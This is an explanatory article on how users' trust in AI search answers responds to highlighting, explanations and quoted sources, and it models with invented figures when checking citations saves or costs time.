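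Li and Aral highlighted statements that had valid references in green and claims for which they had found conflicting evidence in orange. Highlighting lowered trust in the answer even when it included green, and lowered it further when only orange appeared. Participants rated the whole answer, so the results can't show whether the highlighting worked as intended, with readers doubting the orange claims but still believing the green ones.

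The highlighted answers also had no links, so a reader who doubted an orange claim couldn't open a source to check it. Participants spent less time on these answers than on plain ones. Li and Aral cite earlier studies with more practical outcomes, in which highlighting helped programmers find faulty code and alerted shoppers to misleading information.

General explanations had less effect. In Li and Aral's experiment, some participants read a description of how AI search works, including its weaknesses. On average, this changed neither their trust nor their willingness to share, but it increased both among people who had never used generative AI. The description worked poorly as a warning, although it also covered the technology's advantages at length.

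Quoted passages make citations easier to check. In the expert study, people who used Copilot said that pointing at a sentence to see its source helped them understand where information came from. But the researchers didn't measure whether this helped them find errors. A quotation could also raise readers' trust even if they don't read it, just as a link can.

Showing a contradiction between sources should help more than colouring a sentence orange, since the reader can see what the disagreement is about. To test either idea properly, researchers would need to plant errors and count both the errors readers catch and the correct claims they wrongly reject, because trust ratings alone don't measure how well readers tell the two apart.

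### When does checking cost more than it saves?

Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less time than the answer saved, or if a mistake would be costly. The time left after checking is:

time left = S − n × (t + e × r)

Here S is the number of minutes the answer saved, n is the number of citations checked, and t is the time needed to check one. The share of citations that fail is e, and the time needed to find a replacement for each one is r.

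Suppose a report with ten citations saves its reader 30 minutes, and replacing a bad citation takes five minutes. The table compares checking each citation by opening the cited page, which takes two minutes, with checking it by reading a quoted passage, which takes 30 seconds. All these figures are invented.

| Citations that fail | Time left after opening pages | Time left after reading quotations |
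|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 20% | none | 15 minutes |
| 40% | 10 minutes lost | 5 minutes |

If each citation takes two minutes to check, a 20% failure rate removes the entire saving. That rate isn't unusually high, given the audits of AI search described earlier. Two minutes is plausible, since the trained annotators in Rashkin and colleagues' study needed over a minute to check a short conversational answer, even with the source already in front of them.

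A reader can save time by checking only the claims that matter most. Opening the pages for three of the ten citations takes 12 of the 30 minutes, leaving 18. But at a failure rate of 40%, about three of the seven unchecked citations would still be bad.

To decide whether one citation is worth checking, let L be the cost, in minutes, of leaving a bad one in place. Checking pays when e × L is greater than t + e × r, or:

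L > r + t / e

When 20% of citations fail, opening the cited page is worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse for the reader than losing 15 minutes. This is true of a medicine dose but probably not of a film's release date. If only 5% of citations fail, the threshold rises to 45 minutes, so better citations give readers less reason to check and make the remaining errors harder to catch. Quotations that take 30 seconds to check would bring the threshold back down to 15 minutes.
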